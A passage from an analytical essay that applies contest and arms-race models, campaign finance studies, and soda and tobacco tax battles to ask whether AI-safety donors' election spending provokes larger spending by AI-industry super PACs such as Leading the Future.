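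### When the higher spender wins outright

In Tullock's contest, a side that spends a fifth of the money wins a fifth of the time. Other economists assume that the higher spender wins for certain and the loser still pays. This model, called an all-pay auction, has long been used to study lobbying, patent competition and arms races, according to Amann and Leininger (1996). *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) and *Rigging the Lobbying Process* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) applied it to politics.

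If both sides choose at once, each must keep its amount unpredictable, because a rival who knew it could beat it by a dollar. In the example, the industry picks an amount between zero and $100 million, all equally likely, and spends $50 million on average. The safety side spends nothing three times in four and otherwise picks from the same range, so it spends $12.5 million on average and wins one time in eight.

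The two models differ more when the industry can see the safety side's spending before choosing its own. In an auction, if the safety side commits any amount below $400 million, the industry spends one dollar more and wins, so the safety money achieves nothing. In Tullock's contest, $30 million still bought the safety side a 27 percent chance of winning. The argument for restraint is therefore much stronger if politics works like an auction.

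In most elections, money shifts the odds rather than deciding the result. Voters also care about party, incumbency and much else. In *Competition and Free-Riding in Electoral Campaigns with Outside Spending*, Kenkel and Meisels (2023) note that most studies of congressional races have found limited effects from outside spending.

The two models also differ on the effect of spending caps. Che and Gale (1998) showed in *Caps on Political Lobbying* that a cap can increase total spending in an all-pay auction. With a cap of $45 million in the example, both sides spend the full $45 million and each wins half the time. The total rises from an average of $62.5 million to $90 million because the industry can no longer outbid the safety side, which makes it worthwhile for the safety side to compete. In Tullock's contest, the same cap limits the industry to $45 million and the safety side replies with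 $22 million, so the total falls from $80 million to $67 million. US law allows no such cap on super PACs, so the two sides would have to agree to one themselves.

### Arms races

In all these contests, each side asks what another dollar would win. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist, assumed something different in the arms-race model that he developed in the 1930s and that appeared in full in *Arms and Insecurity* (1960). His countries react by habit or fear. Each raises its military budget in proportion to its rival's, lowers it in proportion to the burden of its own, and adds a fixed amount for old grievances:

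*change in own budget = (reaction × rival's budget) − (fatigue × own budget) + grievance*

Whether the budgets settle depends on how strong the reactions are compared with the fatigue. In a simplified version of the model in political dollars, suppose safety-aligned donors permanently raise their budget by $14 million, and the industry answers each additional safety dollar with $1.50 in the next election. The industry adds $21 million. If the safety side answers each additional industry dollar with 20 cents, it adds $4.2 million, the industry adds another $6.3 million, and the increases soon shrink toward zero. The safety side ends up $20 million above where it started and the industry $30 million above.

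If the safety side answers each dollar the industry adds with 80 cents, it adds $16.8 million, the industry adds $25.2 million, the safety side adds another $20.2 million, and each round is a fifth larger than the one before. The model doesn't limit this growth, but in Tullock's contest neither side's best reply exceeds a quarter of its stake, which is $100 million for the industry and $25 million for the safety side.

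No donor can follow Richardson's rule forever, but a network may follow it for several elections if its strategists base each budget on the other side's last one. The models differ most clearly on what an outspent side does. When the favorite adds money, the underdog in Tullock's contest spends less, while a side that reacts from fear, as in Richardson's model, spends more.

There is some reason to doubt that habit determines how much super PACs spend. Goodliffe and Herrnson report in *The Impact of Organizational Characteristics on Super PAC Spending in Congressional Elections* that nearly three-fourths of super PACs in the congressional elections of 2010 to 2016 were active in only one election cycle. Although a group that disbands can't escalate, its donors still can through a later committee.

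### What the contest model leaves out

Tullock's model gives the industry only one opponent, which is its most serious omission for the question of provocation. If safety-aligned donors spent nothing, the industry could win with a single dollar, so practically all of its $64 million would count as provoked. A real industry also faces legislators, journalists and voters who oppose it without being paid to. If their opposition is worth as much as $10 million of ads, the industry's best reply is $53 million when safety donors spend nothing and $76 million when they spend $16 million. The safety money then provokes $23 million of the $76 million, or about $1.40 per dollar, compared with $4 per dollar in the plain model. Much of the spending that looks like a reply to donors may therefore be a reply to these other opponents.

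In the model, one side also wins a single prize outright. AI policy involves many bills and many races, and legislation often ends in compromise. The same formula can represent compromise if each side receives a share of the prize instead of a chance at all of it. *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, includes examples of such sharing. Multiple races are harder to model, because in a one-prize model, money that the industry moves from one district to another would appear as an increase in spending.

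The model assumes that each side knows the other's stake. If the industry estimates the safety side's stake at $100 million when it is really $200 million, a $100 million war chest won't deter the safety side, whose best reply is to spend $41 million for a 29 percent chance of winning. Stakes are especially hard to judge when donors care about something other than money. A rival can estimate what a regulation would cost a company, but not how much a donor would pay to reduce a risk to other people.

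Treating the industry as one actor overstates its reply. If two firms each have half the $400 million stake and don't coordinate, each gains from what the other spends, so together they spend $44 million instead of the $64 million a single actor would. Kenkel and Meisels find the same incentive across House elections, where spending by allies nearly always reduces a committee's reason to spend. This free-riding matters less for Leading the Future, which has two main donors.

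Budget limits reduce spending on both sides. If the safety side could raise only $10 million, it would spend all of it, and the industry would spend $53 million in reply. In the model, an unspent dollar is worth a dollar, but if safety-aligned donors could get only 50 cents' worth of good from it elsewhere, they would act as though their stake were $200 million. If both sides chose at once, their spending would then rise to about $44 million and the industry's to about $89 million.

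Last, people sometimes enjoy winning, or feel they owe it to their side to fight. *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (2022) analyzes contestants who value the outcome for its own sake, and cites experiments in which people put in more effort than theory predicts. If political donors behave the same way, both sides will spend more than the formula implies, and an industry that hates to lose could spend more in reply than its financial stake justifies. The safety side could then have a worse chance of winning than it had before it spent, which can't happen in Tullock's contest when the industry spends only what its stake justifies.

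### Whether campaign spenders respond to each other

American elections supply plenty of data on rivals who spend against each other, but the data don't easily show whether one candidate's spending provokes the other's, because both spend more when they expect a close race. Erikson and Palfrey (2000), in *Equilibria in Campaign Spending Games*, used a formal model of House elections to explain why this also makes it hard to estimate the effect of either candidate's spending on the vote.

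Super PACs have the same problem in an extreme form. Goodliffe and Herrnson left the competitiveness of races out of their analysis, reasoning that super PACs spend nearly all their money in highly competitive ones. *Allocating Unlimited Money* (2021) found that whether a super PAC enters a House race depends heavily on the electoral context. Timing adds to the problem. *Electoral Campaigns as Dynamic Contests* shows that in races from 2000 to 2014, candidates' television spending tended to rise as election day approached.

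Advertising in Senate races from 2010 to 2014 offers more direct evidence that groups respond to a rival's spending as well as to the closeness of a race. The political scientist Kenneth Miller (2015) found that outside groups favored the closest contests, as expected, but also increasingly considered which candidates were running out of money and which faced the most opposing spending. However, this finding concerns how groups divided their money among candidates, not how much they spent in total.

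Kenkel and Meisels fitted a contest model, closely related to Tullock's, to 2,276 House general elections between 2004 and 2020. In the model, opposing money increases a committee's incentive to spend if its side is ahead and reduces it if its side is behind. About 40 to 60 percent of committees, depending on their type and party, had an incentive to spend more in response. That figure is mostly a count of who was ahead, rather than a measurement of how often spending provokes a reply. For a committee that only wants its candidate to win, the model's equations imply that the leading side responds to more opposing spending by spending more. The data determine which side was leading, but they don't test whether leaders behave that way. The draft also reports very imprecise estimates of how effective each committee's money was, and these estimates help determine who was ahead.

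Cox's model also covers primaries, candidates' decisions to run and the positions they take. He used it to simulate the House elections of 2010 to 2018 without super PACs. In races with an incumbent, total general-election spending fell by only 3 percent, because the remaining committees spent 8.5 percent more. Most of the effect on outcomes also canceled out, because both parties had super PACs. When Cox ignored replies by removing the super PACs but holding everyone else's decisions fixed, the model predicted the wrong direction of change in vote share in 40 percent of districts.

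These results come from simulations that assume committees behave strategically. One simulation bears closely on the argument for restraint. In it, Cox banned super PACs for only one party, and the results became lopsided. If the other party had been spending only because the first did, it would have cut back and the balance would have held. Cox concludes that candidates and donors are right to worry about being outspent.

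His results come from two parties that compete for the same seats every two years, but the AI networks spent heavily in primaries, where there is less evidence. Super PACs entered only 13 percent of the primaries in his data. In Republican primaries, he estimates that their money worked about as well as the candidates' own. In Democratic primaries, the estimated effect was much smaller and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A large reply may therefore take more votes from a candidate in a Republican primary than in a Democratic one.

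## How unequal the two sides' resources are

In Tullock's contest model, the side with the larger stake spends more, and no budget limits what it can spend. Real donors also differ in how much money they have and how willing they are to spend it. The AI industry as a whole is far richer than its opponents, yet in the 2026 elections the two networks spent amounts of the same order of magnitude.

### What each side could afford

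Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, by Tom's Hardware's count (2026). The $125 million that Leading the Future once claimed to have raised is about 0.02 percent of that. The four companies are not Leading the Future's donors, but its donors are also wealthy. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* describes one of them, a16z, as the richest venture capital firm in Silicon Valley.

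Anthropic could also afford to give much more than it has. Its share offering in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), and its two gifts to Public First Action equal 0.05 percent of that. For comparison, Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit, nearly four times as much as both AI networks combined.

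Neither side can therefore expect to win by waiting for the other's main backers to run out of money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's analysis of filings, reports that the Leading the Future network had put $7.4 million into general-election races by October 26 and still had $34 million on hand.

### What winning is worth

A company's stake in AI policy is the difference between what it would be worth under the rules it wants and under the rules its opponents want, not its total valuation. Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) explains that federal requirements could reduce profits if they delay new models or force companies to change how their products perform. The size of any reduction depends on details that no bill has settled.

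If strict rules would lower the value of a $1 trillion company by 1 percent, the company would have $10 billion at stake. Public First puts its own midterm spending at more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit. By Tullock's formula, the company's most profitable response to $63 million would be to spend about $730 million, but Leading the Future, which represents more than one company, spent at least $54 million.

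The formula can also be used to estimate each side's stake from what both sides spent. If the industry's $54 million was its best reply to the safety side's $63 million, it acted as though winning were worth about $217 million. The same calculation gives the safety side a stake of about $250 million. These estimates are rough, partly because Public First's total is far above the $23.4 million in independent expenditures its committees reported to the FEC, and presumably includes issue advertising. Using FEC figures for both networks, the implied stakes are about $157 million for the industry and $99 million for the safety side. With either set of figures, the industry spent as though its stake were only a few percent of the $10 billion.

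The safety side's stake is even harder to put in dollars. Some of its donors believe that advanced AI could kill a large part of humanity, and a small reduction in that risk could be worth more to them than everything they own. But they would share the benefit with everyone else, and they can't borrow against it. How much they are willing to spend depends on how they compare AI policy with other causes, such as global health.

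### Why rich industries spend far below their means

Industries normally spend far less on politics than they stand to gain from it. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, 2003) gives the example of defense contractors. They and people associated with them gave about $13 million to candidates and parties in the 2000 election cycle, when the government was spending about $134 billion a year on defense procurement. If contributions reliably bought contracts, the contractors should have given far more.

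Legal limits don't explain the gap, because most corporate committees gave less than the law allowed. Ansolabehere and his colleagues argued that contributions are mostly a form of consumption. Individuals supply most of the money, and they give because they enjoy taking part in politics and can afford to, as they might give to a charity. Ansolabehere and his colleagues also reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether contributions change legislators' votes. In about three-fourths of the cases, the effect was statistically insignificant or in the wrong direction. Even a company with a large stake won't give more if it expects so little in return.

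Their evidence predates super PACs, which can spend enough to end a politician's career. It also doesn't rule out that money can have influence without being spent. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan proposed that an interest group can influence a legislator by threatening to fund an opponent, so its actual contributions are only a small part of the money that gives it influence. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, told the Los Angeles Times that members of both parties were scared that AI donors would repeat what the cryptocurrency network Fairshake had done.

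The two explanations predict different reactions to safety money. If the industry spends little because it expects little in return, new safety spending will provoke a large response only where it makes a contest closer or more important. If the industry relies on a threat, it may spend heavily on a single race to show that the threat is still real, even when the seat matters little.

### Why most large AI companies stayed out

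A federal law that overrides state AI rules would help Google whether or not Google had paid to elect the law's supporters. Each company therefore has a reason to let a16z and the Brockmans pay, which is the free-rider problem that Olson described. The large companies did take part in politics, but through channels they controlled.

| Company | Political spending outside Leading the Future |
|---|---|
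| Meta | Its own state-level super PACs, with $20 million for California and $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft | Ordinary corporate committees that give to federal candidates of both parties |
| Nvidia | No committee of its own |

The Los Angeles Times published these details in February 2026. An ordinary corporate committee raises its money from employees and shareholders and can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election, so it is poorly suited to deciding a race. Meta's super PACs have no such limit. By funding its own super PACs instead of contributing to someone else's, Meta kept control over which candidates and issues the money supported.

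Free riding can't be the whole explanation. Olson expected the members with the most to gain to pay a disproportionate share, and Google and Microsoft probably have more at stake in AI than a16z does. Federal law bars government contractors from giving to federal super PACs, which may have kept Amazon, Google and Microsoft from contributing, since all three sell cloud services to the government. Their executives could still have given personally, as Brockman did, but Leading the Future's filings show no gifts from them as large as his.

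The companies' interests also overlap with Anthropic's. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the investors in a $26 billion private placement alongside Anthropic's share offering, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic has also made nearly $900 billion in computing commitments to partners including Amazon and Google. A supplier with that much business at risk has a reason to avoid a public fight with Anthropic, even if it would prefer lighter rules.

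On the industry side, companies' ties to a16z strengthen the case for joining Leading the Future. A16z has invested in OpenAI, and Truthdig notes that its co-founder Marc Andreessen sits on Meta's board. The industry participants in this contest are a few investors and executives, while several of the richest companies have yet to join. A larger safety campaign could bring in some of those companies, which have more money than all the current donors combined.

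### How few donors each side has

Nearly all of Leading the Future's disclosed money came from a16z ($50 million) and the Brockmans ($25 million), so the network would have been much smaller if either had not donated. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, gave far less, and in October 2026 his spokesperson said he would not give again.

Public First Action depends just as heavily on one company. It has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Anthropic's $40 million can't be spent on elections. But a 501(c)(4) can spend only a limited share of its money on campaigning, so having Anthropic's $40 million for other work lets the group spend nearly all of the remaining $40 million on candidates. Most of the other donors are unknown, so it isn't clear how much of the safety side's election money comes from a few sources.

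Both sides have so few donors that averages from other industries are a poor guide to how either will react. A trade association with thousands of members changes its budget slowly, but Leading the Future's budget can change by a third when one couple changes its mind, as it did when Brockman dropped a second planned gift. The industry could spend much more in response to safety money than the model implies, or nothing, depending on what two or three people think of the last election.

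### What AI shares change

Until November 2026, most of the wealth of Anthropic's founders and staff was in shares they could not easily sell. The company's listing made these shares easier to sell, though not immediately. Anthropic sold shares at $83 on November 18, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion counting all promised shares, and its valuation briefly reached about $2 trillion the next day. By November 24 the share price had fallen below $83. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish report, put the company's market value at just over $1 trillion, which probably excludes shares not yet issued.

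OpenAI was still preparing to list its shares in late October, and in November The Korea Times described it as the next major listing that investors expected. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the company was raising private money at that valuation in September.

Canelakes describes three large pools of Anthropic shares that their owners have promised to give away.

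| Pool | Estimated value | When it could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74B at $87.64 a share | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $76B at about $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80 percent of their shares | $112B at $83 a share | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

Anthropic matches longer-serving employees' pledges three to one. The founders' promises are weaker: the company's prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not chosen the recipients. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. But he expects donors who made their money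 from AI to give more urgently than earlier donors.

Little of this money can go directly into elections. Many employees put their pledged shares in donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants, and US law forbids charities to support or oppose candidates. Charitable money can pay for research, public education and a limited amount of lobbying. It may also free a donor's other money for politics.

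The shares the founders keep matter more for elections. If they give away everything they have pledged, they will still hold about $28 billion at the offering price. A tenth of a percent of that would exceed the Brockmans' whole contribution to Leading the Future. Much of this wealth will become available during 2027, in time for the 2028 elections. It could, for the first time, pay for a large AI safety political fund without corporate money, which contractor rules and shareholders can restrict. Shareholders already have a reason to care, because Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company included the cost of its giving in figures it showed to prospective investors.

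The industry's donors will gain as well. An OpenAI listing would make it easier for Brockman and a16z to sell shares, though they could already afford to spend far more than they did. The new wealth therefore removes one reason to expect the safety side to drop out of a spending race, but does less to change which side could win it.

### A counterweight to the industry or part of it

The Campaign Legal Center, which favors stricter campaign finance rules, counts Anthropic among a very small group of companies and investors using their money to drown out ordinary voters. On this view, Public First and Leading the Future are two factions of the AI industry. NDTV Profit likewise calls both networks unabashed promoters of AI, despite their differences over regulation.

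Anthropic and Leading the Future still have a real disagreement over regulation. In July 2026, Anthropic asked for civil penalties, independent evaluation and a way for governments to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development." Anthropic's own releases would be subject to the proposed powers, although critics argue that the company would gain from them.

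Donors can also give up their personal profit from AI. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, and his wife Cari Tuna founded Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety work. A spokesperson said the couple had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. This removes one conflict of interest, but another remains because the nonprofit's budget will still depend on Anthropic's share price.

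These donors are a counterweight on rules for the most powerful models and on whether states may write their own rules, but they are less likely to be one when a policy threatens the whole industry's growth. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of large AI companies, which would take the same share from Anthropic's shareholders as from OpenAI's. Voters who want to stop data centers likewise can't assume that either network will fund their campaign.

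Commercial rivalry also makes it harder to tell whether safety spending provokes industry spending. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would not give to 2026 campaigns himself but defended donors on his side as responding to competitors' money, according to Birnbaum's *Sam Altman rules out donations in 2026 US elections, backs funding reform*. If Anthropic and OpenAI would have fought over regulation anyway, the same amount given by unconnected donors instead of Anthropic might provoke a smaller response.

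### Lobbying and access to officials

Election totals leave out lobbying, which continues every year and doesn't depend on a close race. Anthropic reported $1.97 million of federal lobbying for the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), an audit by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site gets $2.89 million by adding the filings of every firm on Anthropic's account, but that total probably counts some money twice, because a company's own report normally includes what it pays outside firms.

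At the lower rate, Anthropic would spend about $8 million a year. Meta reported spending about $24 million in 2024, and two years at that rate would nearly equal Leading the Future's election spending. Much of Meta's lobbying had nothing to do with AI, however. Disclosure reports list the subjects a company lobbied on but don't divide the money among them, so no one can use them to calculate how much each side spends on lobbying over AI rules. The safety side's disadvantage is probably larger in lobbying than in elections, since several of the companies that stayed out of Leading the Future have large lobbying operations.

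Some access to politicians costs little. During one visit to Washington in June 2026, Altman met the Republican House speaker, the Democratic leader in the Senate and Sanders, and discussed OpenAI's regulatory agenda at the White House. The Campaign Legal Center says the AI industry gave millions to President Trump's inauguration and received favorable policies in return. This doesn't show that the gifts changed policy, because Trump had his own reasons to favor rapid AI development.

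Anthropic's relations with the administration have been much worse. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026), the government briefly shut down two of Anthropic's models over security concerns, and the military labeled the company a security risk, which led it to take legal action. Anthropic still joined OpenAI and four other companies in signing Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement in September 2026. But the administration's position on regulation remains close to Leading the Future's, and safety-aligned donors can't easily offset that through election spending before 2029.

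### The advantage of blocking a bill

A federal law normally needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. If a bill had an independent 60 percent chance at each stage, it would become law 22 percent of the time. Supporters who guaranteed Senate passage would raise that to only 36 percent, while opponents who guaranteed Senate defeat would reduce it to zero.

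After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman Jesse Hunt said that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" and urged anyone serious about passing it to build a broad coalition. If his network can count on 41 senators, it can block a safety bill even after losing most of its races. Safety-aligned donors have to win over many more politicians, so equal spending does not give the two sides equal chances.

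But the industry also wants a federal law that overrides state AI rules. If none passes, California, New York and other states keep their own rules, so safety-aligned donors need only block preemption. They were on the winning side of the Senate's 2025 vote on a moratorium on state AI laws, even though the moratorium was in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. With Democrats about to control Congress and Trump able to veto its bills, each side can probably stop a federal law it strongly opposes. The administration's plan to challenge state laws in court gives the industry another way to weaken them.

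### Public opinion

Public opinion is the safety side's main advantage. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centers. Transformer reports that Brad Carson, who leads Public First, has said his side needs less money than Leading the Future because the public already agrees with his side. In the contest model, public opposition to AI works like unpaid advertising for the safety side and may also make the industry's spending less effective at persuading voters.

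People who dislike AI don't necessarily support the rules these donors want. A voter may oppose a nearby data center because of electricity prices and have no opinion about outside audits of AI models. Leading the Future's early ads were also about immigration and the economy rather than AI. Ads like these can help defeat a candidate who supports AI rules without changing anyone's view of AI.

Public opinion may matter more than campaign spending once the winners take office. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, but he eventually endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's largest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Although the group's spending could help these candidates win, it could not make them ignore voters who wanted AI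 regulated.

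## How other industries answered reform money

The two AI networks have been through only one election cycle, but other industries have fought reformers for decades. Some of those fights were over ballot measures, where voters decide one question and both sides disclose what they raise. An industry that spends mainly in response to its opponents' money should spend little against reformers who have none, while one that responds mainly to the measure itself should spend heavily whether or not the reformers have money.

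### Soda taxes before the large gifts

In May 2012 the city council of Richmond, California, a city of about 105,000 people, put a one-cent-per-ounce tax on sugary drinks to a November vote. According to Richmond Confidential (2012), the American Beverage Association, the trade group of Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and their competitors, soon began paying for a campaign against it. Richmond Confidential's *Anti-beverage tax coalition quadruples campaign spending in efforts to defeat Measure N* (2012) reports that opponents had spent $2.2 million by the end of September and supporters $25,293. Opponents had raised $2.6 million by November 1. Communities for Better Environment's *Locals React to Anti Soda Tax Campaign in Richmond* (2012) puts the supporters' fundraising at about $50,000.

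There was so little reform money that almost none of the industry's money can have been a response to it. A spokesperson for the opposition said it would "spend what is necessary," according to Ballotpedia's *City of Richmond Tax on Soda, Measure N (November 2012)*. The association was also the only funder of a campaign against the same tax in El Monte, near Los Angeles. *This Week in the Soda Tax Wars* (Kanhema and Hobbs, 2012) reported that the El Monte campaign had spent $1.3 million by early October.

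The soda industry fought Berkeley's proposed soda tax in 2014 partly because other cities might copy it, according to The Nation's *Big Soda Is Outspending Its Opposition 10-to-1 to Fight a Soda Tax*. The American Beverage Association put more than $2.4 million into the race, while the tax's supporters raised about $930,000, including more than $600,000 from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York.

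In Berkeley, the industry's spending came first and provoked the reform money. KQED reported that Bloomberg gave $83,000 after press coverage of how much the association was spending. In a later call covered by The Columbian, his adviser said Bloomberg had stayed out until he worried that the opposition's spending could change the result. The adviser had a reason to present the gifts as defensive, but the order of events supports his account.

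San Francisco voted on a soda tax the same day. Bloomberg gave nothing to that campaign, but the association still spent $9.2 million. KQED's *Soda Tax Fundraising Flat* (2016) puts the total raised by both sides at $9.5 million, which would leave about $300,000 for the supporters.

| Vote | For the tax | Against | Order of the large gifts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richmond, 2012 | $0.05M | $2.6M | Industry only | Lost by more than 2 to 1 |
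| San Francisco, 2014 | $0.3M | $9.2M | Industry only | 55% in favor, but needed two-thirds |
| Berkeley, 2014 | $0.9M | $2.4M | Industry, then Bloomberg | Passed with 76% |
| San Francisco, 2016 | $12M | $22M | Industry, Bloomberg, industry, Bloomberg | Passed |
| Oakland, 2016 | $10M | $7M | Industry, then Bloomberg, then both | Passed |

The margin in Richmond comes from *Report Highlights Influence of Soda Industry in Beating Back Anti-Obesity Measures*. Most of the 2016 totals come from MapLight's *In $50 million battle, soda tax advocates triumph* (2016). The figure for Oakland's opponents comes from SPUR (2017), a Bay Area planning group. SPUR says Oakland's supporters spent nearly $7 million, which seems too low, since Fortune (2016) reported that Bloomberg alone had given their campaign $9.1 million by November 3.

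The industry spent about $25 per resident in Richmond, where the tax's supporters had almost no money, and about the same in San Francisco in 2016, where they had $12 million. The threat of a tax was enough to make the industry spend heavily. But it spent only about $11 per resident in San Francisco in 2014, so something led it to more than double its spending there within two years.

### Bloomberg's gifts in 2016

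By late August 2016, the soda industry had reserved about $9.5 million of television time in the Bay Area, according to HuffPost's *Big Soda Spends Millions On 'Unethical' San Francisco Area Ads*. Supporters of Oakland's soda tax had raised $18,545. Bloomberg began giving on August 31, and his gifts soon reached about $1.7 million each in San Francisco and Oakland. At that point the industry's reservations were nearly $10 million, according to Medical Xpress' *US soda-tax battle bubbles up in San Francisco Bay Area* (2016). His first $3.4 million had therefore made little difference to the industry's television plans.

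The best evidence of provocation comes from early October, when the association added $9.1 million to the $9.8 million it had already put into San Francisco. When Mission Local (2016) asked why, the campaign's spokesman, Joe Arellano, pointed to nearly $9 million that Bloomberg had given since August 31, and to the 42 measures competing for voters' attention. The association's new money followed Bloomberg's and nearly matched it, which is consistent with a reply, although Bloomberg's money covered several cities.

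But Arellano's side had a reason to present its spending as a defense against a billionaire. The industry may also have planned to spend late anyway. Before Bloomberg's gifts were known, Sarah Roache, a public health lawyer at Georgetown, told KQED that the companies might be waiting until just before the vote. They had done this in Philadelphia, where they began an advertising blitz only days before a city council vote on a soda tax.

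Bloomberg responded with more money. By October 18 he had given about $5 million in San Francisco and $4.7 million in Oakland, according to KQED's *Soda Tax Ballot Fight Gets Super-Sized Contributions*. By November 3 he had given $9.3 million and $9.1 million, a combined increase of about $8.7 million. The industry's total for the two cities rose by about $5 million between October 18 and the election. Even if all of that was a response to Bloomberg, it was less than 60 cents for each additional dollar he gave, though the industry may have run out of time to spend more.

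Over the whole campaign, the industry raised or spent about $29 million in the two cities, $19.5 million more than it had reserved in ad time in August. The supporters raised $22 million. If their money provoked all of the industry's extra spending, each reform dollar provoked just under 90 cents. The true figure is probably lower, because the industry would have bought mail and more ads anyway. It could be higher if the association reserved so much time in August because it expected Bloomberg to give money, as he had already given $1.5 million to the winning side in Philadelphia.

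San Francisco's two votes seem to point to a larger effect, but the threshold for passing the tax fell between them. From 2014 to 2016, the supporters' money rose by about $12 million and the industry's by about $13 million. The 2014 measure needed two-thirds of the vote because it reserved its revenue for nutrition and health programs, while the 2016 measure left the revenue unrestricted and needed only a majority. The 55 percent the tax received in 2014 would have been enough to pass it in 2016, so the industry had a good reason to spend more whether or not Bloomberg gave anything.

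A comparison of the two cities in 2016 suggests that the industry's spending depended more on what it stood to lose than on how much reformers raised. Supporters raised nearly as much in Oakland as in San Francisco, but the industry spent three times as much in San Francisco, which has about twice as many people. The comparison is imperfect because the cities share a television market, so the San Francisco committee's ads also reached Oakland voters.

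The beverage industry's most effective response isn't included in these totals. In 2018, after losing in four cities in one day, the industry got California to ban new local soda taxes until 2031. According to *Examining the Role and Strategies of Advocacy Coalitions*, the ban may have been part of a trade in which the industry withdrew a ballot measure that would have required a two-thirds vote for new local taxes.

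### Tobacco companies and winnable fights

The tobacco industry became more selective about which ballot measures it fought. *Enacting tobacco taxes by direct popular vote in the United States* (Lum, Barnes and Glantz) covers 22 state votes on tobacco taxes between 1988 and 2008. The industry ran large campaigns against all of the first nine taxes but defeated only four. It then developed a model of voters' attitudes to predict which taxes it could defeat. It fought only five of the next 13 and defeated four of those five.

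Washington State's 2001 tax increase was the first that tobacco companies didn't oppose, reportedly because they didn't think they could win. A Philip Morris lawyer warned colleagues that staying out might encourage other states to raise their taxes, but the companies also stayed out of the next five campaigns. They understood the value of a reputation for fighting every tax, but wouldn't keep spending money to maintain it in states where they expected to lose.

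Health groups' spending does not predict the tobacco industry's spending well. *Tobacco Industry Media Efforts to Defeat State Tobacco Control Ballot Initiatives*, a chapter in a National Cancer Institute monograph, gives both sides' spending in seven campaigns. In Massachusetts in 1992, health groups spent $1 million and the industry spent $7.1 million. In Colorado in 2004, health groups spent twice that $1 million, but the industry spent only $112,000 because early public support for the tax was so strong that companies decided not to seriously oppose it. In Missouri in 2012, supporters of a tax outspent opponents by nearly three to one, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Tobacco Industry Wins Tax Battles*. Tobacco companies gave just over $800,000, and the tax lost.

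California held four of the most expensive votes.

| Year | Proposed increase per pack | Health side | Industry side | Vote in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $0.25 | $1.6M | $21.4M | 58%, passed |
| 2006 | $2.60 | $16.2M | $66.3M | 48%, failed |
| 2012 | $1.00 | $18M | $48M | 49.8%, failed |
| 2016 | $2.00 | $35M | $71M | 64%, passed |

The 2012 amounts are based on the California Fair Political Practices Commission's *Who is Funding the Statewide Ballot Measures?* (2012). A KCRW report from before the vote gave a figure of only $11.2 million for the health side.

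From 2006 to 2012, the health side's money rose slightly while the proposed tax fell from $2.60 to $1, and the industry cut its spending by more than a quarter. From 2006 to 2016, the health side's money doubled, while the industry's rose by only 7 percent, less than inflation. In both comparisons, the industry's spending followed the size of the tax more closely than its opponents' budget. Comparing only 2012 and 2016 can't separate the effect of the tax from that of the health side's money, because both rose along with the industry's spending.

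The timing in 2012 is also evidence against the idea that reform money provoked the industry's spending. By April, the tobacco companies already had more than $23.5 million for the June vote, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Big Tobacco adds nearly $9 million to fight against cigarette tax* (2012). That was more than the health side raised in the whole campaign. Bloomberg gave $500,000, about 1 percent of what the industry raised.

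An industry campaign can hurt a proposal even when reform money didn't provoke it. Lum and colleagues found that support fell by a median of 15 percent between the first poll and the vote when the industry actively opposed a tax, and by 4 percent when it did not. Part of the difference arose because the companies chose to fight the weaker proposals.

Washington State's carbon fee is harder to interpret. In 2018 voters rejected Initiative 1631, a fee on carbon emissions starting at $15 a ton. Oil companies, led by BP, supplied most of the roughly $31 million raised against it, while supporters raised about $16 million. Two years earlier, oil companies had spent little against Initiative 732, a carbon tax whose supporters had much less money. This is what we would expect to see if supporters' spending provoked the industry. But the 2018 fee also had a better chance of passing, because a broad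 coalition supported it, while parts of the environmental movement had opposed the 2016 tax. The oil companies could have been responding to that better chance, as the tobacco companies did, rather than to the supporters' money.

### The business mobilization of the 1970s

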